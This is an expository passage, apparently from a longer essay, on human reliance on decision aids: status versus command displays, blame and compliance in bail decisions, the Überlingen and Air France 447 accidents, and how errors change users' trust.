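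The formula gives a second reason. Suppose a check takes 10 units of effort: 7 to work out the situation and 3 to compare it with the aid's output. The officer with the status display has to work out the situation anyway, so a check takes her only 3 more units. The officer with the command display needs the full 10. If both aids are wrong 5% of the time and a check is worth 4 units of effort to each officer, checking is worthwhile only with the status display.

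If this is right, people may check commands less without being biased. The status display isn't necessarily better overall, because the officer who uses it spends the 7 every time, even when a command would have been right.

The argument also assumes that users of a status display assess the situation themselves, but they may adopt the aid's assessment instead. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had to choose the treatments themselves, and wrong disease scores still misled them. Users of a status display have to think about what to do, but they can do that without questioning the status it shows.

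Manzey and colleagues tested the idea directly in their first experiment. One group's aid gave only a diagnosis, and another group's aid also listed recommended actions. These two groups opened similar shares of the necessary readings and took almost the same time to issue the correct repair order (28.3 and 28.5 seconds). Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when it came alone, and seven of 14 did when it came with recommended actions.

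This is only weak evidence against the idea. With 14 students in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the recommendations runs from 30 percentage points fewer errors to 44 points more. The two aids were also more alike than their descriptions suggest. Each diagnosis had a matching repair order, so a student who read "valve leak" knew which order to send. The added list mainly saved students from having to remember the other steps. Both groups could therefore act without diagnosing the fault themselves, and both were told to check.

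The night-time experiment also found no difference in checking between an aid that only diagnosed faults and one that diagnosed and repaired them, but only 16 students used each aid. In Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle experiment, students were very slightly worse at judging the accuracy of the aid's information when it came with a recommendation. The icing and targeting experiments found that wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports, as one would expect if people check commands less. But these experiments measured decisions, not checking, so people may have checked both equally often and found wrong commands harder to spot.

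A better test would use a task like ship navigation, where the same passing distance can call for different turns depending on the rules and the traffic. The user of a status display would then have to work out which turn to make. The readings would have to stay hidden until someone opened them, as in the capsule, so that researchers could see what each group looked at before turning.

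## How blame and rules make users comply

A user may check a recommendation, conclude that it is probably wrong, and follow it anyway to avoid blame. If she overrules the aid and things go badly, people will want to know why she ignored the advice. Had she followed it, she could have said that the aid recommended what she did.

### The cost of overruling an aid

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their main example, a judge decides whether to jail a defendant until trial or release him. She makes a mistake if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or releases someone who then commits a crime or misses his court date.

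Let *J* be the loss from wrongly jailing a defendant and *R* the loss from wrongly releasing one. After taking the algorithm's advice into account, the judge estimates the chance, *p*, that the defendant will offend or fail to appear. She should jail him only if *p* is above *J*/(*J* + *R*), by the same reasoning as for the preventive drug's cut-off.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a loss, Δ, which the judge suffers if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and he offends. Only she bears this loss, and the harm to the public is the same as if the algorithm had advised release. When the algorithm advises jail, she now jails anyone whose risk is above *J*/(*J* + *R* + Δ), a lower threshold than before.

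Suppose *J* and *R* are both 1, Δ is 2, and the judge puts the risk at 40%:

| | Average cost to her of jailing | Average cost to her of releasing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra blame | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Release |
| Extra blame for overruling advice to jail | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × (1 + 2) = 1.2 | Jail |

The judge follows the advice to jail the defendant even though she thinks there is a 60% chance it is wrong. Her threshold for jailing has dropped from 50% to 25%, so she will also follow that advice for any defendant whose risk she puts between those figures. If she puts the risk at 10%, she will still release him, because she is unlikely to be wrong. The extra loss therefore matters most in uncertain cases.

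McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such a loss might exist. The first is that institutions look harder at mistakes made against advice. A doctor accused of malpractice, for example, has to show that she followed accepted practice. This pressure is often lopsided. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so a judge who overrules advice to release is unlikely to get into trouble. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but will probably not end up in court.

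The other reason is loss aversion, which can operate even if nobody is watching. People may compare the outcome with what would have happened if they had followed the advice, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the judge gives losses twice the weight of gains, the effect is the same as setting Δ equal to *R*. In the example, her threshold would fall to 33%, and she would still jail the defendant with a 40% risk.

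Blame wastes some of the benefit of advice, but not necessarily most of it. In another of the paper's examples, the judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail if its number is above a half. If both mistakes cost 1, the paper's formulas give these error rates:

| | Wrong decisions |
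|---|---|
| Judge alone | 25% |
| With advice, no extra blame | 12.5% |
| With advice, Δ = 2 | 14.1% |
| With advice, and she never releases anyone against it | 18.8% |

In this example, the advice helps even the most frightened judge, because the algorithm's number is as informative as her own. But if she would be right 90% of the time alone and the algorithm is right only 60% of the time, always following it would cut her accuracy to 60%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none when people fear overruling it. Without that fear, advice can't do harm in their model, but only because they assume that people give it the right weight. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that people often give it the wrong weight.

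Reduced blame can also make people check the aid's advice less. An officer who would bear only half the blame for a mistake made on the aid's advice has half as much to gain personally from catching it.

A status display doesn't entirely avoid the problem. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as an implied recommendation to order a test. If she doesn't and the patient turns out to be ill, a lawyer can use the score against her almost as easily as an explicit instruction.

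### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Agencies usually introduce a risk assessment and a recommendation at the same time, which makes it hard to test whether real decision makers respond to the recommendation itself. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a case in which the recommendation came later.

In 2011, court officers in Kentucky were already using a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24 for the risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court. They phoned a judge, who could hear whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to get out of jail.

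In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set bail without money for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. After it, that share rose by about 15 percentage points compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, and it rose for every risk score from 0 to 13.

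This comparison covers very different defendants, so Albright also looked at those just either side of a cut-off. A defendant with a score of 13 poses nearly the same risk as one with a score of 14, but after June 2011 only the first had a recommendation. The defendant with a 13 also had a better risk label, "moderate" instead of "high", and was less likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in bail decisions from the later one. The table shows how much more often judges set bail without money for defendants just below each cut-off than for those just above it.

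| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high: the recommendation also changes after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate: only the label changes | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 points may slightly overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk label, which had been optional. If the label had the same effect whenever a judge considered it, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 in the bottom row implies that judges considered it in about 80% of cases before the law. Up to a fifth of the label's effect could then be included in the 6.2 points. Albright calculates that the label's effect was at most 8.1 points, which leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges set bail without money for only 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so the recommendation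 increased that share by roughly 30% to 40%.

The true uncertainty is wider than that range, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and the calculation treats the estimates in the table as exact. A different check gives some reassurance. People charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors were obviously low-risk, so the judge should have learned little from the label. Even for them, the share given bail without money rose about 15 percentage points from 66%.

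Albright thinks the recommendation worked by reducing judges' liability. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that she had done what the state recommended. The arithmetic is similar to that in McLaughlin and Spiess's example, except that their example adds a penalty for overruling advice, while here the judge gets less blame for following it. Suppose a judge gives wrongly jailing someone a weight of 1 and wrongly releasing someone a weight of 4. She will jail anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame for a wrong release, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and a defendant with a 25% risk now goes free.

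The study did not measure liability, however, and the recommendation could have worked in other ways. Judges may have wanted to carry out the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. They may also have learned from the recommendation. A judge can't tell from "moderate risk" how likely a defendant is to offend, and she may take a recommendation to release him as a sign that the risk is smaller than she thought. This explanation doesn't fit defendants with clean records and minor charges well. In a later abstract, Albright says more generally that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

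Judges' behavior around elections also suggests that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. But judges who fear looking soft on crime might detain more high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm, so the finding doesn't show that they were afraid of overruling the advice in particular.

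Judges also follow recommendations that contain mistakes. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl. The guidelines recommend a sentence based on the details of a case. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommendation, and these errors affected the sentences judges gave.

Even after the 15-point rise from 31%, Kentucky judges overruled the recommendation in more than half of the low- and moderate-risk cases. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants can put up the money, and they go home whether or not it is required.

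The Kentucky study doesn't show that the extra compliance was a mistake, either. About 90% of defendants qualified for a recommendation of bail without money, but judges had been setting it for only 32% of all defendants. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Legislators evidently wanted judges to be more lenient. If fear of blame had made judges too strict, a recommendation that shielded them from blame may have improved their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that pressure to comply can help when the decision maker's priorities already differ from those of the aid's designer. Whether the pressure helped in Kentucky depends on whether the legislators or the judges had the better priorities.

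### Why pilots have to obey a collision warning

A firm rule can penalise people for overruling an aid even when they turn out to be right, a case McLaughlin and Spiess consider briefly. If the penalty for overruling advice to jail is 1.5 and the loss from wrongly jailing someone is 1, a judge will jail a defendant she knows to be harmless. Such a rule would be absurd in a courtroom, but there are better reasons for it when two airliners are about to collide.

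Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by radio. If another aircraft may be on a collision course, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, a status display in which a voice calls out "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "climb, climb".

Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same height. They will miss each other if one climbs and the other descends, but they may collide if both climb or both descend. A perfect status display in each cockpit would not solve this problem, because each crew would know where the other aircraft was but not which way it was about to go. If each crew chose up or down at random, they would choose the same direction half the time.

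Two ships that meet head-on can both turn right, because each then turns away from the other. A similar rule doesn't work for aircraft that avoid each other by changing height, because if both climb, they are still at the same height. The two collision-avoidance systems therefore exchange messages, so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend.

Each crew's command is good advice only if the other crew obeys its own. Suppose one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, and the second crew will descend with probability *q* and otherwise climb. Climbing then separates the aircraft with probability *q*, and descending does so with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is 99%, the first crew should climb even if they can see a good reason to descend, unless that reason also makes the other crew likely to disobey. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who overrules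 the algorithm uses her own knowledge, whereas a crew that overrules its system makes the other crew's instruction dangerous, and the other crew may have no way of knowing.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been at about 36,000 feet, under the control of a centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened in both cockpits.

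| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "Descend, descend". The crew start to obey about two seconds later | The crew start to descend. In the same second, TCAS: "Climb, climb" |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the order to descend |
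| 22 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew report their descent to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "Increase climb" |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between their instructions. Three seconds after the system's first "climb" command, a pilot with no duties on that flight pointed it out. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but he pushed forward again after the controller repeated the order.

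They also had plenty of status information. Before the first alert, they had spent more than a minute and a half discussing the other aircraft, which they could see on a display. The night was clear, and the commander said the other aircraft was in sight. Half a minute before the collision, the navigator predicted that it would pass beneath them. The controller also told them it was ahead to the right, when it was on the left.

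The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's command instead of the system's. Pilots normally have to follow a controller's instructions, and this crew had already begun to descend when the system issued its command to climb. The three pilots and the navigator had all trained on the system within the previous two years, but the BFU found that its rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the systemic causes. The other systemic causes concerned the Zurich centre, where managers had for years let one controller work alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. The immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the system's advice.

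The Boeing's crew also died, although they followed their instruction to descend. Descending would have moved the aircraft apart if the Tupolev had climbed, but the Tupolev descended too, so they stayed at nearly the same height until they collided at 34,890 feet.

The BFU's remedy was a clearer rule. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, it wrote that the system is designed for crews to respond to a resolution advisory in only one way, by following it. The crew may have to depart from a controller's instructions or the usual rules on right of way until the danger has passed. A general instruction to use good judgment would not have been enough, because the Tupolev's crew had a plausible reason for what they did.

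### Air France 447

Some other cockpit commands come with an exception to the rule, and the crew have to recognise when it applies. The flight director, for example, calculates how the pilot should steer to stay on the chosen path and shows the result as green crossbars in the middle of the main flight display. The pilot follows the bars by raising or lowering the nose, or by banking.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings failed.

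According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigators, the crew should have switched off the flight directors, which can give wrong commands when the airspeed is unreliable. The crew left them on, and their crossbars disappeared and reappeared several times. By contrast, the autopilot and automatic thrust control came back only if a pilot pressed a button. The BEA thinks this difference "probably played a role in the accident".

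The report is more cautious about the pilot himself. It says that the crossbars "could have influenced" his actions, especially his reaction to the stall warning, but not that he definitely followed them. The crossbars were easy to see, and their return implied that they were valid again. The report also says that a flight director may give commands opposite to what a pilot should do as a stall approaches.

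The aviation magazine AIN ran a stronger headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). But AIN also notes that the flight recorder had not captured what the flight director was doing, so investigators had to reconstruct it. Even a perfect reconstruction could not show whether the pilot was looking at the flight director's bars.

The BEA also gives other possible reasons for his actions. Neither co-pilot had practised recovering from a stall at high altitude. The stall warning was misleading, because it stopped when the measured airspeed fell very low and started again when the nose came down. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling up, which silenced it. This could have led him to believe that pulling up was right, whatever the crossbars showed.

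A crew can obey "climb, climb" without working out why the system issued it. But the Air France crew had to realise that their airspeed readings had failed before they could know to ignore the flight director. The BEA found that many messages appeared on their screens after the autopilot switched off, but none helped them identify the airspeed problem.

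## How wrong advice lowers trust in an aid

A user who fears blame may follow advice she distrusts, but one who is free to choose may reject good advice because the aid was wrong last time. Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, since each error is evidence that the aid is less reliable than the user thought. But if she loses so much trust that she goes back to her own judgment when the aid's is better, her decisions will get worse.

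### How trust changes from case to case

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe these changes by treating a user's trust as *S*/(*S* + *F*), where *S* and *F* are running totals for successes and failures. Each success adds a fixed amount to *S*, and each failure adds a different, usually larger, amount to *F*.

In this invented example, a ship's officer starts with *S* = 6 and *F* = 4, which gives a trust of 60%. Each success adds 1 to *S*, and each failure adds 3 to *F*. The aid is wrong only in the sixth of ten cases.

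| Case | Advice | *S* | *F* | Trust | Trust if she never notices the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 6 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | Right | 7 | 4 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | Right | 8 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | Right | 9 | 4 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | Right | 10 | 4 | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | Right | 11 | 4 | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | Wrong | 11 | 7 | 61% | 75% |
| 7 | Right | 12 | 7 | 63% | 76% |
| 8 | Right | 13 | 7 | 65% | 78% |
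| 9 | Right | 14 | 7 | 67% | 79% |
| 10 | Right | 15 | 7 | 68% | 80% |

The error lowers the user's trust by 12 points, nearly as much as the first five recommendations had raised it. She would need nine correct recommendations to get back to 73%. But if she never finds out that the advice was wrong, she counts it as another success and her trust keeps rising.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured such changes directly in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. They showed 75 people a long series of pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, people chose alone, saw an aid's suggestion, and chose again. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

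| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Earlier experiments with far fewer failures had also found that errors lowered trust more than successes raised it. In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after every trial. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and fell sharply the two times it failed. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern even though their least reliable aid was wrong 12 times in 40.

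Correct advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, which makes sense because advice that only confirms an answer is less useful. Wrong advice lowered trust more when people gave up a right answer for it than when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues call this an outcome bias, since the aid had made the same kind of mistake either way. But people are probably more likely to give up their own answer when they trust the aid, so their trust may also have dropped more because it started higher.

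### Whether people overreact to errors

In this experiment, an error lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. This may not be an overreaction. If the officer in the example gave successes and failures the same weight of 1, then at a trust of 73%, a success would add 1.7 points and a failure would take away 4.6, because her trust has more room to fall than to rise.

If people give successes and failures equal weight, the fall in trust after an error is *T*/(1 − *T*) times the rise after a success, where *T* is the current level of trust. When Yang and colleagues compared errors with successes in otherwise matching trials, the falls were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises. Equal weights would produce those ratios at trust levels of 72% and 76%. Participants' final ratings averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability, so the changes in trust are roughly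 what equal weights would produce.

Fitting the rule to people's ratings gives better evidence of an extra penalty for errors, because the rule already accounts for how little room ratings near the top have to rise. Guo and Yang did this for 39 people who steered four simulated drones while the drones alerted them to possible threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Failures generally had a larger weight than successes. The rule didn't fit everyone's ratings. Four people reported almost no trust throughout, and some others' ratings swung up and down too much for the rule to fit.

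*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) reports fitted weights of 3.79 for a robot's successes and 4.54 for its failures, a difference of only about 20%. People probably give errors extra weight, but perhaps less than the raw changes in trust suggest.

The weights also determine the level at which trust settles, which is *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*) for an aid that is right with probability *r*, where *s* is the weight of a success and *f* the weight of a failure. For an aid that is right 90% of the time, weights of 1 and 3 give a trust of 75%, while the robot weights give 88%. A trust rating of 75% isn't necessarily a mistake, because trust is an attitude and not an estimate of reliability. But people often do underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids when asked directly, as Skitka's students did. *Decision-making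 efficiency with aided information* suggests that they may expect a machine to be perfect, and so react strongly when it isn't.

Guo and Yang's rule ignores the order of events, so the officer's trust after ten cases would be 68% whether the error came first or last. People's judgments do seem to depend on order. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several learning rules using data from 240 students who identified ships with an aid's help. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next one, and the latest outcome had a large effect on their estimates.

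In the rule that fitted best overall, a person keeps two running estimates of the aid's reliability, one slow and one fast. After a success, each estimate moves part of the way towards 100%, and after a failure, part of the way towards 0%. The person uses the slow estimate unless the two are far apart, which suggests that the aid's reliability has changed. In the group whose aid began at 90% reliability, the slow estimate moved 3% of the way on average and the fast one 35%, and people switched to the fast one when the gap exceeded 31 points.

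With those averages, someone who starts with both estimates at 90% will hardly react to a single error, but will lose confidence after two in a row:

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Judged reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| First error | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| Second error | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| Next success | 85% | 60% | 85% |

Someone with a lower threshold would switch after the first error. The students varied a good deal, and some barely changed their estimates. They were also judging reliability, which is only one part of trust. Still, the result suggests that an error can lower trust sharply for a short time, and that trust can recover from a brief run of errors faster than Guo and Yang's rule implies.

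*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar short-term drop. When people trusted an AI's prediction and did worse as a result, they trusted it less and made larger errors on the next task. This finding is exploratory and may exaggerate the effect. Trust can only backfire when a person has trusted the AI, so trust would tend to be lower on the next task even if the bad outcome had made no difference.

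### Which errors cost the most trust

An error on an easy task may lower trust in an aid more than an error on a hard one. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an aid that missed some of them, either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, even though it made no mistakes there, and they did worse overall. In a second experiment, easy errors again did more damage than difficult ones, and false alarms had about the same effect as misses.

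People may have judged the aid as they would judge a person. A lookout who misses a tanker in clear weather will probably also miss a fishing boat in fog. The same reasoning can fail for a machine, because the tasks that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for a person.

A newer experiment found no clear penalty for errors on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

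The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid about one cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from one cent more to three cents less. A three-cent difference would be about as large as the effect of two additional errors, so the experiment can't rule out that easy errors matter quite a lot.

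The two experiments also differ in what "easy" meant to the participants. Madhavan and colleagues' participants searched for the targets themselves, so they could see that the aid had missed something obvious. In the first stage, Anthis and colleagues' participants only watched the tool work, and a diagram with three boxes may not have seemed much easier for a computer than one with seven. Anthis and colleagues cite two other studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after it failed on easy tasks, so such failures may affect people's opinions more reliably than their bids.

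The bids also show that people don't always overreact to errors. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents if the tool succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents if it succeeds half the time. The value falls by 20 cents from the better tool to the worse one, but the bids fell by only six. People undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one. They may have wanted to avoid risk, or doubted that they could write instructions as well as the people in the demonstration.

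Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that visible errors lower trust more when people don't know why the aid might make them. An explanation could let users limit their distrust to certain cases. For example, an officer who knows that rain causes radar errors can doubt the aid in rain and still trust it in clear weather. But an explanation could also make her too forgiving of an aid that is wrong too often.

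People may also forgive other people more easily than machines. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported a pattern called algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues describe it as people abandoning simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and punishing the tools more harshly than they would a human adviser. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) contrasts this with 2019 work by Logg and colleagues on people relying too much on algorithms compared with human judgment. Both findings could be true if people favour the algorithm at first and change their minds after seeing it fail.

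People also lose trust in other people who make errors. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a technician's failure lowered people's trust in the technician but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI involved. The researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed. Because the failure was the technician's, the result doesn't show what people would have thought if the AI had made the mistake.

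An officer who stops using an aid usually relies on her own judgment instead, not another adviser's. So whether she can do better alone matters more than whether she judges the aid's mistakes more harshly than a colleague's.

### From lower trust to lower compliance

In the ship-steering experiments with Caskade, students learned how well they had done after every trial. In an earlier version by Wickens and colleagues, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise, students followed the aid's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance than when they did not.

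Lost trust is only one possible reason for that gap. The students complied with 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left, which went against the rules they had learned. They might have rejected many left turns even if they had never seen the aid make a mistake.

Compliance also doesn't necessarily need to match reliability, although Pharmer and colleagues imply that it should by trying to bring the two closer together. Suppose a student has to choose left or right with an aid that is correct 87% of the time, and she can't tell which advice is wrong. If she follows a random 71% of the recommendations, she will choose correctly about 65% of the time (0.71 × 0.87 + 0.29 × 0.13). Following 87% of them raises this to 77%, but she would do best to follow them all and be right 87% of the time. A student who could always spot the wrong advice would also comply 87%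 of the time, but she would make no mistakes.

These students were not choosing at random, and the aid was only slightly more accurate than people working alone. Rejecting its advice may therefore have hurt them less than this calculation suggests.

In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues tested whether students would rely on Caskade more when the problem was harder. A problem was hard if the two turns would leave the ships at similar distances, making it difficult to see which was safer. The aid made more mistakes on these problems, as a real one probably would. It gave the right direction on 24 of the 32 trials that called for a turn, four fewer than in the first experiment.

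| Difficulty | Trials | Wrong recommendations | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 0 | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 3 | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 5 | 64.3% |

Compliance fell as the problems got harder, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected it to rise. The students spotted more wrong advice on hard problems, but that only partly explains the fall, because they also complied significantly less with correct advice on hard problems than on medium ones. Compliance with correct advice did not differ significantly between medium and easy problems.

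Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from the feedback that the aid was less reliable on hard problems, so they trusted it less there and followed it less as a result. They also suggest that the students may have been overconfident about solving hard problems themselves. But the students rated their trust only once, at the end of the session, so the experiment can't show whether trust was lower on hard problems.

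Compliance could have fallen even if trust never changed. Suppose a student ignores the aid and finds the correct turn on 80% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. She will appear to comply with correct advice at those same rates, because she and the aid agree whenever both are right. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each person's answer before showing the advice. The Caskade experiments did not record a first answer.

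*Guided By AI* (2024) reports a similar surprise in a task where people explored data with an AI's suggestions. The researchers expected more trust on difficult tasks, but people reported slightly less. The AI's lower accuracy on those tasks does not seem to explain this, because people's trust had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the AI they used (0.05).

Trust and compliance were only loosely related in the Caskade experiments. The meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found a similar gap between trust and dependence, meaning how much people relied on the aid, when experimenters changed an aid's reliability. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the effect on trust was more than twice as large as the effect on dependence. For example, if a less reliable aid lowered trust by one standard deviation, dependence would fall by less than half a standard deviation.

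Part of this difference may come from busy users who keep following an aid they distrust, and part from how researchers measure trust and dependence. They measure trust by asking users directly about the aid, but they measure dependence by users' choices, which also depend on the particular case, how tired the user is and what she would have done anyway. These other influences make choices vary more, so the effect on dependence looks smaller in standard deviations.

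A sharp fall in trust ratings does not show that people have stopped using an aid or are using it badly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI more directly. They argue that trust ratings do not show whether people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Why users both follow wrong advice and abandon good aids

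The same users can follow bad recommendations and reject good ones in one session. In the earlier Caskade experiment, students followed 85% of the wrong recommendations. If the overall compliance figure of 71% covers all the advice, they followed only about 69% of the correct ones. Perhaps the wrong recommendations favoured right turns, which the students preferred anyway.

The officer can easily miss a wrong recommendation until she has seen an aid fail. Once she notices an error, she may start to reject correct advice.

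An officer trusts an aid less after catching an error, even if she catches it before acting and it does little damage. An error she never discovers doesn't lower her trust, though it can do a great deal of damage. For example, her ship might pass much closer to another than it needed to without her ever learning that a different turn would have been safer. Laboratory experiments that give participants the right answer after every trial exclude this possibility, so they probably overstate how quickly people learn to distrust a bad aid.

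Users are also most likely to notice errors in cases they could have judged themselves. An officer can see that the aid is wrong when the other ship is close and the weather is clear, but in fog she may have nothing to compare its advice with. The errors she knows about will therefore come disproportionately from cases where she needed the aid least. If her distrust spreads to difficult cases, as it did in the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, she may reject the aid's help when it would be most useful.

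But noticing an error can also make people safer, as it did for the students in Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the students' trust fell sharply after failures, but they kept using the aid. After an error, users can still benefit from the aid's correct recommendations if they check each recommendation instead of rejecting it unchecked.

### Errors in commands and errors in status reports

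It is unclear whether a wrong command lowers trust more than a wrong status report, because none of the experiments above tests this directly. Guo and Yang's drones reported threats and Strickland and colleagues' aid identified ships, so both were status displays. Caskade gave commands, but there was no version that only reported the situation. Gegoff and colleagues found no difference in trust when they added recommendations to their vehicle task, but that average covers both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much a single error lowered trust.

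A wrong command might lower trust more than a wrong status display because it is more likely to lead to a bad outcome. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice lowered trust by about a third more when it led people to abandon a right answer than when they kept it. A user can also more easily blame the aid for a bad turn if it told her to make it. With a status display, she chose the turn herself and may accept some of the blame.

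A status display can reveal errors that a command display would hide. Suppose an aid misjudges the passing distance in 20 of 100 cases, but only five of those errors are large enough to change the recommended turn. An officer may notice all 20 with a status display, but only those five with a command display. If each failure she notices counts three times as much as a success, her trust will settle at 80/(80 + 60), or 57%, with the status display and at 95/(95 + 15), or 86%, with the command display.

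Each of the five wrong commands would probably lower her trust more than an average wrong distance would, since all five could lead her to make a bad turn. But each would need a weight of about 14, instead of 3, to bring her trust down to 57%. That is a far bigger penalty for harmful errors than Yang and colleagues found, although the errors in their study were wrong answers in a picture-memory test, which are much less serious than a near miss at sea.

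## When the gain from recommending outweighs the loss

A shipping company could program the same computer to show either a status ("closest approach 150 metres") or a command ("turn right 30 degrees"). If officers do better with the command when the computer is right, and worse with it when the computer is wrong, the better choice depends on how often the computer is right.

### A threshold for reliability

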